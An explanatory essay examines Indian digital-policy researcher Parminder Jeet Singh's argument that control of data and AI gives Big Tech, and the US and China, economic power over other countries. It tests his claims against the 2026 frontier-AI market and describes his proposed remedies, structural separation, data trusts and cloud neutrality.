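# Parminder Jeet Singh's critique of Big Tech power in artificial intelligence

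## Who is Parminder Jeet Singh, and how does he say data becomes economic power?

Parminder Jeet Singh is an Indian researcher on digital policy and a former executive director of IT for Change, a non-governmental organisation in India that works on digital technology and social justice. He argues that economic power now comes from holding data about how people and firms behave, and from turning that data into guidance they come to depend on. A few companies do this on a global scale, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Singh calls them Big Tech, and in 2020 gave Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Alibaba as examples. He expects such companies to end up running whole sectors of the economy, from transport to health care. Countries with no such companies would then depend on the countries that have them.

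### Career and publications

Singh worked on internet governance, the long-running debate over who should set the rules for the internet, before he turned to artificial intelligence (AI). He was a special advisor to the UN's Internet Governance Forum and sat on two UN working groups, one on improving that forum and one on international internet policy. According to re:publica's 2019 conference biography, *Parminder Jeet Singh*, he was also the first elected coordinator of the Civil Society Internet Governance Caucus, a global network of campaigners.

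In India he has worked closer to government, including as a member of the group that framed the country's first draft e-commerce policy. In September 2019 the information technology ministry put him on an eight-member expert committee on non-personal data, meaning data that cannot identify an individual. The order, reproduced by SCC Online, names Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, as chairman. The committee reported in July 2020 and called for regulation that would let society share such data, according to PRS Legislative Research's summary, *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*. The *Digital Economy Report 2019* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, credits Singh with "major substantive inputs" in its acknowledgements. He cites both the UNCTAD report and the draft e-commerce policy in his own work, but because he helped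 produce them, they are not fully independent support for his views.

His main writings date from 2019 to 2021. *Economic Rights Over Data* (2019), written with Jai Vipra, argues that communities, including groups of workers and traders, should hold the primary economic rights over the data they contribute to platforms. *Economic Rights in a Data-Based Society* (January 2020) is a study for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, written with public sector unions in mind. His fullest diagnosis is in *Breaking up Big Tech* (June 2020), a working paper published by the Data Governance Network, an Indian research group. A notice in the paper states that the views are the author's and not necessarily those of his organisation, though Singh thanks his IT for Change colleagues and says he could not have written it without them. He and Anita Gurumurthy, also of IT for Change, then drafted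 *Economic Governance of Data* (2021).

### From data to control

In 2009, oil companies dominated the list of the world's ten most valuable firms. Ten years later, seven of the ten had business models centred on data. Singh begins with how much these newcomers give away. Microsoft grew rich by selling Windows, yet in 2015 it offered Windows 10 as a free upgrade. Google provides the Android phone system for free. He reasons that if the technology is free, the companies' wealth must come from something else.

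Singh attributes the economic power of data to what he calls digital intelligence, the insight that a company draws from data and uses to direct economic activity. The methods for producing it range from simple statistics to advanced AI, and he sees data as its unrefined form. He prefers the term to "AI" because he wants a word for an economic resource, and "AI" suggests a set of techniques. He compares the present shift to the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over physical work from people and animals, and whoever owned the machines led the economy. Machines are now taking over intelligence, and he expects ownership of that intelligence to matter at least as much.

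Data becomes economic power in roughly the following steps. A company launches an app or website useful to people in some sector and charges little or nothing for it, while advertisers or venture capitalists cover the cost. Speed is important because each new user makes the service more useful to the others (the network effect), and a company with an early lead tends to keep it. Everyone who buys, sells, drives or searches through the service leaves a record. In time the company has data about the sector that hardly anyone can match, and it can add more by buying data or forming partnerships. It processes the data on cloud computers to extract digital intelligence about who wants what, where, when and at what price.

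The company uses that intelligence first to coordinate the people and firms in the sector, then to reorganise what they do, and finally to control them. Singh acknowledges that this creates value, but the company can share some of it with suppliers and customers to keep them from leaving. It also makes small changes to rules and incentives that bring their habits into line with its own model. Eventually they cannot work well without its guidance, and everything they do under that guidance produces more data, which improves the guidance further. He calls the resulting lock-in "nearly irreversible".

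Singh argues that a competitor could not run the same loop because intelligence has a "uniquely centralising quality", stronger even than the network effect. He says a combined dataset yields many times more insight than the same data in separate hands, and a system works better with one coordinating "brain" than with two.

Singh's argument depends heavily on those reasons, but he gives little support for them. The claim about the brain is an argument from analogy, and markets are a well-known example of coordination without a brain. He supports the claim about datasets with only one web article, from Telia, a telecommunications company. If more data helps less and less beyond some point, a rival with a fraction of the data could come close in quality, and the loop would be much weaker. Singh writes as if there were no such point, saying that data and intelligence "keep going up infinitely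 in quick loops".

### Uber, Didi and Google

Singh's most detailed example is Uber. Before ride-hailing, a driver who had dropped off a passenger might go back to a taxi stand or take a telephone booking from someone miles away. Singh points out that the driver had no way of knowing whether another customer was waiting round the corner, perhaps wanting to go the same way. A company that can see every car and every request does know, and it can use that knowledge without owning any cars.

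Singh thinks little would change if a regulator forced Uber to let drivers set their own fares and turn down trips. Drivers would still lack the information to decide well, and they would earn more by following the app than by guessing, so they would choose to hand the decisions back to Uber. He notes that when California devised a new legal test for who counts as an employee, Uber changed its app to give drivers more independence and protect its claim to be only an intermediary. In Singh's view, Uber gives up little control by granting this independence, because the contract was never the main source of that control.

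Singh writes that Uber drew drivers in with incentives and high earnings, and that their earnings fell steeply once they depended on it completely. He cites a news report on the debts of drivers for Uber and its Indian rival Ola. The fall in earnings fits his theory, but the end of investor subsidies could also explain it. Singh attributes the early earnings to the efficiency of an intelligence-run system, while his June paper describes venture capital paying for cheap services in a platform's early years. If investors were also paying for the drivers' bonuses, earnings would fall when the subsidy stopped, regardless of what Uber knew about traffic. The example shows drivers' dependence on a dominant buyer of labour more clearly than it shows what data contributed to that dependence.

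Singh sometimes makes stronger claims. Uber had started to offer its drivers financial services based on their data, and in the June paper he says this could trap them in endless loan cycles, "thus enslaving them forever". His source for this forecast is an opinion article in the Guardian, whose headline also uses the word "could".

Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, shows how data from one business can give a company influence over another. It began by organising taxi drivers on an app. By 2018 it was advising global carmakers on vehicle design, because it had records of how people use cars. In the January study Singh says that Didi was helping to design cars for Volkswagen, although the Reuters story he cites reported that the two companies were still in talks. The example still supports the general point, because Didi had never made a car but had knowledge that was useful to long-established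 carmakers.

The process was at an earlier stage with Google in health care. Google's sister company DeepMind had partnerships with Britain's National Health Service and some American hospitals. Google had a deal to buy the fitness-tracker company Fitbit, and its Android software ran on most of the world's mobile phones. Singh infers from the partnerships and the Fitbit deal that Google mainly wanted the health sector's key data so that it could reorganise the sector, rather than to sell technology to hospitals. He also predicted in January 2020 that the first prompt for medical care would "very soon" come from a wearable device rather than a visit to a doctor.

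### Why data would count for more than intellectual property

Singh says that in the industrial economy, factory owners led the value chain, the sequence of firms that takes a product from raw material to customer. Over the past half-century, the lead passed to firms with strong intellectual property, such as patents and designs. These firms could send manufacturing to poorer countries and keep most of the profit. He thinks the lead is now passing to whoever holds a sector's data.

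Singh likes to quote the head of the German carmaker Daimler, who said in 2015 that he feared Google and Apple more than other carmakers. He worried that Daimler might end up like Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles phones for Apple, with Daimler building the cars and Google or Apple supplying their "brain". Carmakers had the patents, the engineering skill and the money, so Singh asks what Google and Apple had that they lacked. His answer is skill with data, which, unlike a patent on a gearbox, carries over from one sector to the next. Waymo, the self-driving company that shares a parent with Google, already bought cars from established makers and installed its own hardware and software in them.

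Singh's case also includes a legal argument, which may be the stronger one. Anyone can use an idea once it is public, so its owner needs laws and courts to control it. Data can stay on a company's servers, and Singh observes that Big Tech can therefore capture its value through technical barriers, with little help from the law. Companies can also use these barriers for enforcement. An online marketplace can delete a seller at once, whereas the owner of a shopping mall may need a court order to remove a shopkeeper. Singh adds that patent law began partly as a way to spread knowledge, since inventors who received exclusive rights for a limited time were less inclined to hoard what they knew. Nothing similar obliges a company to release its data after twenty years.

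Singh's claim that data will outrank intellectual property is a prediction, and he writes only that the advantage is "likely to exceed" that of patents and designs. His most striking number is also a forecast, a 2019 estimate that Waymo might within ten years be worth more than Ford, General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Honda and Tesla together, and it is evidence of what some investors expected. The distinction between data and intellectual property is also less clean than he makes it, because companies use copyright, patents and trade secrecy to protect the software that turns data into intelligence.

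### The ecosystem as the unit of power

Singh thinks regulators who worry about Big Tech should look at digital ecosystems, but most of them look at platforms, the online spaces where buyers meet sellers or passengers meet drivers. A digital ecosystem, in his sense, is all the firms, workers and users in a sector whose activity one company organises through its software, data and digital intelligence. The company begins with a platform and goes on to build an ecosystem, which can reach back into the factory through sensors on machines and forward into the home through phones and smart speakers.

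Alibaba is his best evidence that the difference is real. Unlike Amazon, it did not make or trade goods in competition with the sellers on its marketplace, yet it handled 58% of online sales in China. When e-commerce grew too slowly for its ambitions, it approached small neighbourhood shops. The owners kept their shopfronts and Alibaba took over the supply lines. Customers of these shops do not visit an Alibaba website, so there is no platform in the usual sense, but Alibaba still directs what reaches the shelves. The Indian conglomerate Reliance entered the business in much the same way, offering small shopkeepers free or cheap software before it had an online store.

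Singh suspects that Amazon's move into selling its own products, which many critics see as the heart of the problem, is a temporary tactic. By running a few highly data-driven businesses, a platform puts pressure on independent producers to adopt its systems. Once they do, it can withdraw from the low-value physical work and manage those who do it. He thinks food-delivery companies that open their own kitchens are starting to do the same. If so, banning platforms from competing with their own sellers would slow the process but not stop it, so he proposes separating four layers of the business, from data collection to the final service.

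The withdrawal had not happened when Singh wrote, and he presents it as what business logic would suggest. The idea of an ecosystem as an enclosure is also hard to apply when a driver can keep two ride-hailing apps open on one phone, or a shop can sell through several marketplaces. Where using several services is easy, nobody is wholly inside one company's ecosystem, and each company has to keep offering terms good enough to keep people. Singh would presumably reply that one company's intelligence becomes so much better than its rivals' that people have no real choice. This again raises the question of whether the advantages of more data ever level off.

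### Two digital powers and everyone else

Singh applies the same reasoning to countries. His central figure comes from UNCTAD, which found that in 2019 American and Chinese companies accounted for 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms. Europe had 4%, and Africa and Latin America together had 1%. UNCTAD also found that seven companies (Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba) made up two thirds of the total market value, and that the United States and China had more than 75% of the world market for public cloud computing.

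The 90% figure shows that ownership was extremely concentrated in 2019, but it does not measure how far any economy depended on those owners. Market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and a company's home country is a poor guide to where its customers and workers are. Singh relies on the account of lock-in described above to argue that economies depend on those owners.

Singh writes that even the European Union faced "digital colonization", something unthinkable two decades earlier. He cites an interview with Bob van Dijk, then chief executive of the technology investor Naspers, who said that India should never become a digital colony like Europe. Van Dijk's phrase is a businessman's opinion rather than a research finding, but Singh's own reasoning is more specific. He argues that a country that hires its intelligence from abroad keeps the physical work, such as driving,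 delivering and assembling, but lets foreign companies decide how that work is done. He expects this digital dependency to be stronger, and more open to exploitation, than dependence on foreign industry, because the foreign company would direct daily activity inside the country and constantly learn from it.

Singh argues that if digital power were mainly a matter of technology, Europe, with its many scientists and strong industry, should have been a contender. China nearly caught up with the United States in about fifteen years, though he guesses that it started with weaker software skills than India. Chinese policies let domestic companies run live services for a huge population, and the companies learned by doing so. He concedes that heavy investment in technology also played a part. He therefore sees the "AI race" between China and the United States as a contest over where the controlling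 centres of the world's digital ecosystems will be. His argument also implies that dependency comes from policy and that policy could change it, though few countries have a home market comparable to China's.

Other countries might then have to choose a side. Singh points to US pressure on allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks, and to the phone software Huawei was developing after it lost access to Google's. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, had warned in 2019 of a "digital Berlin Wall". Singh also quotes the AI scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expected most countries to become economic dependents of whichever power supplied their AI software. Trade restrictions were already in place by 2020, but Singh writes only that the world "may" divide fully into two camps.

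He still held this view after ChatGPT appeared. In *An ‘Atmanirbhar’ AI Will Benefit India. Here’s Why* ("atmanirbhar" is Hindi for self-reliant), a 2023 article for the Hindustan Times, he objected that India's central bank had shortlisted seven foreign companies to develop AI for supervising the financial system. He argued that removing people's names from the data would not be enough, because the patterns that remain are valuable in themselves. He thought that relying on foreign AI would prove more "colonising" than the industrial dependence of the colonial era, and that the bank would find it almost impossible to remove such a system once it was in place.

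### How far the pattern would spread

Singh predicts that digital transformation will come to every sector "as surely as industrial revolution mechanized all sectors", and that the concentration of power will intensify as it matures. He names hotels, food, health, education, agriculture and manufacturing as likely to follow commerce and transport. But he says that in 2020 change was well advanced in only a few areas, including urban transport, travel and consumer goods. Businesses in those areas mainly match large numbers of buyers and sellers. Steel mills and primary schools work differently, and the paper describes early moves by technology companies into such fields but gives no example of a company already in control of one.

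The prediction is also hard to check while it is still unfolding. Singh argues that dominant companies build their position out of sight, run losses for years and delay the visible effects. A sector without a dominant digital company can therefore count as one where the company's dominance is not yet visible. He has a practical reason for not waiting, because if lock-in is close to irreversible, a regulator who waits for proof will get it too late. But the same reasoning would justify acting against a threat that never arrives. The clearest evidence against him would be a sector that came to rely on data and AI throughout and still had several suppliers that customers could leave without much loss.

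## Does his account of monopoly and dependency fit frontier AI?

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, was still mostly a research field when Singh wrote his 2020 papers. It has since become a large market, so his predictions can now be tested. His warning about dependency holds up well, and recent events extend it to China. His claim about data holds up less well, because computing power and capital now seem to matter more. The evidence on monopoly is mixed, since the older tech giants own much of the computing infrastructure but two of the three leading developers began outside them.

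### What Singh has said since ChatGPT

Singh's known comments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, date from 2023. *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy*, published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of Big Tech, dates his Hindustan Times article on self-reliant AI to 25 April of that year. The article's original web address also includes Sharad Sharma's name, so Singh may have had a co-author. In the version republished by IT for Change, he treats ChatGPT mainly as the moment when the public noticed how powerful AI was. His own worry is about AI inside government. He argues that a foreign system fed with Indian data would still have foreign "key controls", and that later adjustments would not remove the biases it picked up from foreign training data.

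A few months later, *Sovereign in AI* (2023), Sourabh Lele's article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, quoted Singh asking whether a country that does not control its data can have sovereign AI. Singh also raised computing power as a separate problem. He said AI had come to need so much of it that people could no longer buy their own and would draw it from something like an electricity grid. For the moment, he said, India depended on Amazon or Microsoft.

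IT for Change's list of his work ends with the April 2023 article and includes nothing on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of downloadable models, or on any later model. Applying his argument to the market of late 2026 is therefore an inference from his earlier writing.

### The old giants and the new leaders

In 2020 Singh thought the computer industry was becoming less open. A corner shop could once assemble a personal computer from parts made all over the world, and software ran on many companies' machines. Now, Singh wrote, the dominant digital companies were developing their own chips, clouds, stores of data and AI software, and selling consumer services built on them. If that continued, one would expect the same companies to control frontier AI.

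Their spending fits the prediction. Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. That adds up to as much as $740 billion. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, reported that the same four spent about $410 billion in 2025. The build-out has strained even these companies. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reported that it had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash than their businesses brought in.

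Three of the four, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also dominate the cloud. An older article, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech Not Only Market But Also Knowledge and Information Gatekeepers*, reported that they held about 65% of cloud infrastructure services. It noted that companies building AI applications depended on those clouds and often rented ready-made AI from the same three companies.

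The giants have also invested in the newcomers. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) names four challengers that seemed ready to disrupt the market in early 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI. Two years later, only OpenAI, backed by Microsoft, and Anthropic, backed by Amazon and Google, were on the institute's list of key players. In January 2025, Google agreed to invest another $1 billion in Anthropic, according to a news report cited in the institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*.

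The ranking of models is much harder to explain as a simple extension of the old monopolies. In mid-November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had no model in the top three despite their spending.

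How much this counts against Singh depends on how much control a stake in a developer gives the investor. A large investor shares in the profits, and a cloud supplier earns money whenever its customers train or run a model, but neither role necessarily brings control over what the model does or who may use it. These ties can also weaken. The AI Now Institute cites a 2024 New York Times report of strain between Microsoft and OpenAI, and by November 2026 Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, which would give it money that did not come from Amazon or Google. So the old monopolies have extended into the computing that AI runs on, but they have not gained the same degree of control over the models.

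Singh could reply that OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming Big Tech. His theory concerns a position in the economy, and new companies can fill it, as Google once did. That reply is fair, but he also described the lock-in around an established digital company as close to irreversible. He would still have to explain how these two companies overtook several of the best-established ones within a few years, without a search engine, a shop or a social network to start from.

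### Has the market become a monopoly?

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), by the economist Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who had written *Economic Rights Over Data* with Singh, makes a better argument that AI tends towards concentration. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems on which other products run. Training one costs a great deal, but serving another customer costs very little, so the cost per customer falls as a company gains customers. This pushes the market towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Scarce talent, data and computing power, along with intellectual property protection, add to the pressure. Because the market might extend to the entire economy, Vipra and Korinek suggested that governments may need to regulate the leading producers like public utilities.

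Their argument rests on ordinary costs and does not depend on Singh's claim that intelligence works best with one "brain". The cost of competing has risen steeply since 2023, but three years later the market still has no single winner. Google held first place on the Artificial Analysis index in late October 2026 with a model open only to selected users, and had lost it by mid-November. The companies also compete on price. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

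One likely reason is that serving customers has become more expensive than the 2023 argument assumed. A model that works on a task for hours occupies chips the whole time, so even the company with the best model cannot take over everyone else's customers if it is short of chips. The result so far is an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, which Vipra and Korinek had also allowed for. Customers anywhere can use the competition between sellers to bargain for better terms. But the three leading sellers are all American, so this competition does less to reduce other countries' dependence on foreign companies, the problem Singh cares about most.

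### Data, chips and capital

The data Singh considered decisive was mostly records of behaviour, such as who travels where and who buys what. Frontier models, by contrast, learn first from huge quantities of text and code, much of it on the open web, and Lele notes that the technology giants themselves build datasets by scraping the internet. If records of behaviour were decisive, OpenAI should not have been able to compete with Google and Meta.

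This does not entirely refute the claim. Singh was mostly writing about how particular sectors are reorganised, and a company that wants to use AI to run hospitals will probably still need hospital data. Developers can also learn from how customers use their models. But a newcomer can reach the frontier without a private store of behavioural data, though it needs enormous computing power.

An article on Bot Populi, a website on technology and society, contrasts AI companies with the "asset-light" digital companies of the previous decade. Singh describes Uber as able to direct a city's cars without owning any. A frontier developer has to build or rent data centres and fill them with specialised chips. ORF America's *Global AI* puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, with most of it going to economies that already led in research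 and hardware.

Scientific talent is a poor substitute for that money. According to ORF Middle East, a research group, China produces 17.8% of the world's papers on AI, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%, yet India has no frontier model. Singh had noticed the same mismatch in Europe and credited China's rise largely to practice in running live services, but by 2026 the cost of chips looks like a better explanation.

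Companies need computing power to compete, but skill still decides much of how well they do. Citing Stanford University's *2026 AI Index*, the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and attracts about 23 times as much private investment as China. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the leaders. Within the United States, Meta is not among the top three despite its resources.

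If computing has displaced data as the scarce resource, several parts of Singh's argument change. He describes a loop in which use produces data and data produces better guidance. A version of it may survive in frontier AI, where customers bring revenue and revenue buys chips. Outsiders can break into that loop more easily, because investors can give a newcomer billions of dollars but not twenty years of Google searches. The role of physical capital also changes. Singh's sequence ran from factories to patents to data, and frontier AI partly reverses it by making the ownership of machines important again. His 2020 examples of Big Tech did not include Nvidia, whose chips even customers of its Chinese rivals now go abroad to use.

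The most important change is that a state with authority over the chip supply chain gains a form of power that hardly figures in Singh's account of how companies gain control. Advanced chips are physical goods that a few companies make, so officials can count them, license them and stop them at a border. Data is harder to control because it is easy to copy and hard to track. Indian debate has moved in the same direction. *India's quest for sovereign AI* (2026), from the Mumbai foreign policy think tank Gateway House, describes a shift from wanting sovereignty over data to wanting it over technology more broadly.

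### What the United States can switch off

The gap between countries remains very wide. High-income countries have 17% of the world's people but account for 87% of notable AI models and 91% of venture-capital funding, according to World Bank figures quoted in The Express Tribune. The clearest evidence of what dependence on these countries' models and money can mean came in the summer of 2026.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). A foreign bank or ministry that had built a service on either model would have needed a substitute for nearly three weeks. Switching to OpenAI would still have left it subject to Washington's influence, since OpenAI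 limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

This supports Singh's conclusion more than his reasoning. He describes a danger that grows slowly through lock-in, but in June a government gave an order and a company complied. That didn't depend on anyone having collected data, and the same thing could happen to a country that bought its oil from a single supplier. Singh comes closer in his 2023 article, where he warns that hostile actors could use India's financial data as a weapon. But that weapon is still knowledge of India, whereas in June it was access to the product.

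The other case is China, which Singh counted as one of the two digital powers. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. Chinese developers, including Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had been using Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

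In 2020 Singh thought the world might split into an American and a Chinese camp. By late 2026 the separation was far from complete, and leading Chinese developers still relied on American chips. China is therefore dependent itself, even though other countries depend on it as a supplier.

India's position is closer to the one he described. Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's India AI Mission, said in December 2025 that the country's use of AI was growing faster than its capacity to build its own systems, according to IANS's *India must catch up and leapfrog in AI*. Tech Policy Press's *India's AI Summit Could Prove to Be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* also points out that India promotes its public digital systems as an alternative to Big Tech while relying on large investments from those same companies.

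### Does a downloaded model end the dependence?

The strongest evidence against Singh's account is that a country can now obtain a very good model without needing permission for each use. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A three-month delay hardly matters for most of what a school or a tax office might want.

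The gap is wider in some respects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity, where being behind can be dangerous. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased models, and Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of the Chinese progress may also depend on American models. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) quoted an unnamed US official who saw distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

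Singh argued in 2020 that companies can give technology away without losing power. Microsoft's leaders had once denounced free software as a "new communism", but the company later became one of its champions and remained powerful. Giving Android away had not weakened Google either. The comparison only partly fits open-weight models, because a model on a ministry's own computers need not send anything to its developer, whereas a phone that uses Google's services sends data back to Google. By Singh's own theory, this should prevent lock-in. The Indian central bank, for example, could run such a model on its own premises, keep its financial records there, alter the model and keep using the same version for years. The model would still contain some of the foreign assumptions that worried Singh, though the bank could try to train them out.

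Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, but the largest models still need expensive hardware. According to the World Bank, low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in shared data centres. A government without its own machines would have to run a free model in someone else's cloud, perhaps Amazon's or Microsoft's, which is what Singh complained about in September 2023.

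It would also need somebody to keep releasing new models. C. Vijayakumar, chief executive of the Indian technology company HCLTech, has warned that developers such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek might restrict their models in future, according to Inc42's *India Needs To Build Own LLMs To Reduce Reliance On Other Countries*. Developers cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded, but at the current pace a year-old model is far behind. If the chip rule slows Moonshot down, it will affect everyone who relies on Kimi, including countries that the rule does not mention.

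A country that can download a model but cannot train one is still dependent in Singh's sense, because it relies on foreign companies for its chips and its next model. His 2023 article offers a standard for judging how dependent it is. In it, he praised the European Central Bank for keeping a standing list of European and foreign suppliers for its supervisory AI and choosing among them for each task. In India, he objected to handing the whole system to one foreign company. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own machines comes fairly close to the European arrangement. Its position is roughly that of a factory that imports its machine tools, which would suffer if deliveries stopped but is not managed by a foreign company. Singh considered this older, industrial kind of dependence the milder one.

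## How would he break up Big Tech's power over AI?

Singh proposes structural separation, a rule that bars a company from working in two or more specified layers of an industry. He divides the digital economy into four layers: data, cloud computing, digital intelligence, and consumer services. Under the full version, a company that held a city's travel records could not also own the computers that process them, develop the traffic-prediction software, or run the taxis. He wants a new law and a new regulator to enforce this because he thinks governments' existing tools were designed for the industrial economy.

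### Why the existing tools fail

In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for using Android phones to strengthen the dominance of its search engine. It also fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information about its takeover of WhatsApp. Singh considers such penalties "too little too late". He says companies adjust their business slightly to satisfy the ruling but keep control of the intelligence. He notes that Facebook's share price recovered within eight weeks of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which revealed that a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of users. The share price is weak evidence for his view, and he does not look at what Google changed on Android phones after the fine.

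One problem with competition law is that an authority has to define a market before it can decide who dominates it. In 2014 the Competition Commission of India treated online shopping as part of retail in general. In 2018 it accepted that e-commerce might be a separate market, but concluded that no platform was dominant because there were several. An appeal tribunal overturned that decision in 2020 and told the commission to investigate.

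The strongest remedy Singh found under discussion was the American legal scholar Lina Khan's proposal to stop platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them. India already applied such a rule to foreign-funded e-commerce companies. Singh expects platforms to stop competing with their sellers eventually anyway, and he says the ban would not reduce their market power. Unlike a shopping mall, an online marketplace can grow without being limited by distance, floor space or crowds, and it can keep raising its charges to sellers even if it sells nothing itself.

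He also draws on a deal by Reliance, whose digital arm, Jio, was free to both run a marketplace and sell on it, an advantage over Amazon and Walmart-owned Flipkart. In 2020 Jio sold about 10% of its shares to Facebook and gave up that freedom. Singh infers that a link to WhatsApp and its data was worth more than the freedom to do both, though Facebook's money may also have influenced the decision.

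Regulators can also set rules on conduct, which lawyers call behavioural remedies, such as requiring a platform to explain its rankings, share certain data or treat all sellers alike. Singh supports such rules but doubts that anyone can enforce them well, because digital businesses change quickly, nobody has devised data audits comparable to financial ones, and the evidence sits on the company's own servers. Separation appeals to him because a regulator can impose it in advance and does not have to detect each new abuse.

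Singh expects lock-in to be nearly irreversible, so he would act before the digital economy settles and before the harm is visible. The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic since 2020 suggests there was more time than he thought, at least in AI.

### Data in the hands of trustees

The company that runs an app usually keeps the data its users produce. Singh would have personal data go to an independent manager instead, which would give the app access for the purposes the user had agreed to. The app could still work in real time because software would connect it directly to the manager. Japan has licensed "information banks" that do something similar, but their use is optional. Singh expects Big Tech to find ways around any optional scheme, so he would make independent management compulsory where needed.

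Singh would put data about machines, roads, weather or anonymous groups of people into shared pools that he calls data infrastructures. Companies that collected important kinds of data would have to contribute it, and a business that used a pool could not also run it. Other businesses would get access for free, on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, or through a regulated market, depending on the data and what it cost to collect.

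In *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law*, Singh and Gurumurthy (2020) propose a legal basis for requiring companies to share data. Data about a community would be that community's common property, like a forest or pasture, while companies would keep the data they generate mainly within their own operations. An independent National Data Trust would decide what companies must share. A company that collects community data might sometimes get exclusive use of it for a limited period, as with a patent.

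In a January 2021 talk, Singh told start-ups that little would change quickly. India's expert committee planned to begin with a few health datasets, and the regulator would choose which fields companies had to hand over. *Rationale for Non-Personal Data (NPD) Governance* (Bawa, 2021) reports that Singh told the start-ups, "Don't make data hoarding your competitive advantage", and that he wanted companies to compete on the intelligence services they built on shared data.

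Sharing data would do less to open up frontier AI, where developers already train on much the same public web. Singh raised a version of this problem in 2020, when he warned that open data might help the giants most because they would have the best AI and the computers to exploit it, which newcomers would lack. He therefore thinks data sharing is not enough without action on the other layers.

### A neutral cloud

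Cloud neutrality is the principle that cloud computing should be open to all businesses on equal terms. It extends net neutrality, the rule that a telecom network should carry all internet traffic without favouring any of it. Singh wants cloud companies to rent out storage and processing without looking at their customers' data, using it for other purposes, or benefiting from anything derived from it.

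In 2020, Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered AI tools, often free, alongside cloud storage. Some of those tools needed access to the stored data, and contracts could be vague about what the provider might learn from it. Some businesses saw a risk in relying on a rival's cloud, and Walmart asked its suppliers to stop using Amazon's.

Singh saw a better model in GAIA-X, a European project to connect many cloud providers through common rules on security, data sharing and switching providers, since customers who can switch easily are harder to exploit. An Indian government white paper proposed similar "open digital ecosystems" for sectors such as transport. Singh called for laws to back both efforts and for public investment in domestic data centres, because he did not expect either to succeed on good intentions alone.

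Equal terms are harder to define when chips are scarce. Singh compares a neutral cloud to a road that any vehicle can use, perhaps for a toll. But a frontier developer may want tens of thousands of chips for months, and somebody has to decide who gets them first. If the cloud company sells to the highest bidder, it treats everyone alike, but the richest developers still get the chips. A neutrality rule for AI would need to cover how providers ration capacity, which Singh does not discuss.

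### Distributed intelligence

Singh regards the intelligence layer as the main source of power. He wants a society's digital intelligence to be spread out "in space and ownership", with many organisations holding parts of it and combining them when useful.

Singh gives the example of a group of hospitals that use a technique called federated learning. Each hospital keeps its patients' records, trains a model on them, and sends only what the model has learned to a central body, which combines the results into a better model. He adds that the hospitals should own this model together through a trust and each decide how to use it, so no outside company could tell them how to run a ward.

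A private company could also develop the model, but it could not run hospitals or sell any other service in the sector directly to consumers. Singh applies the same rule to transport. Google could develop AI for moving people around a city, as long as it offered the technology to carmakers and fleet operators on equal terms and stayed out of their businesses. Uber could develop AI for its own operations and sell its data or insights to a specialist developer, but it could not become a specialist AI supplier to other ride-hailing companies.

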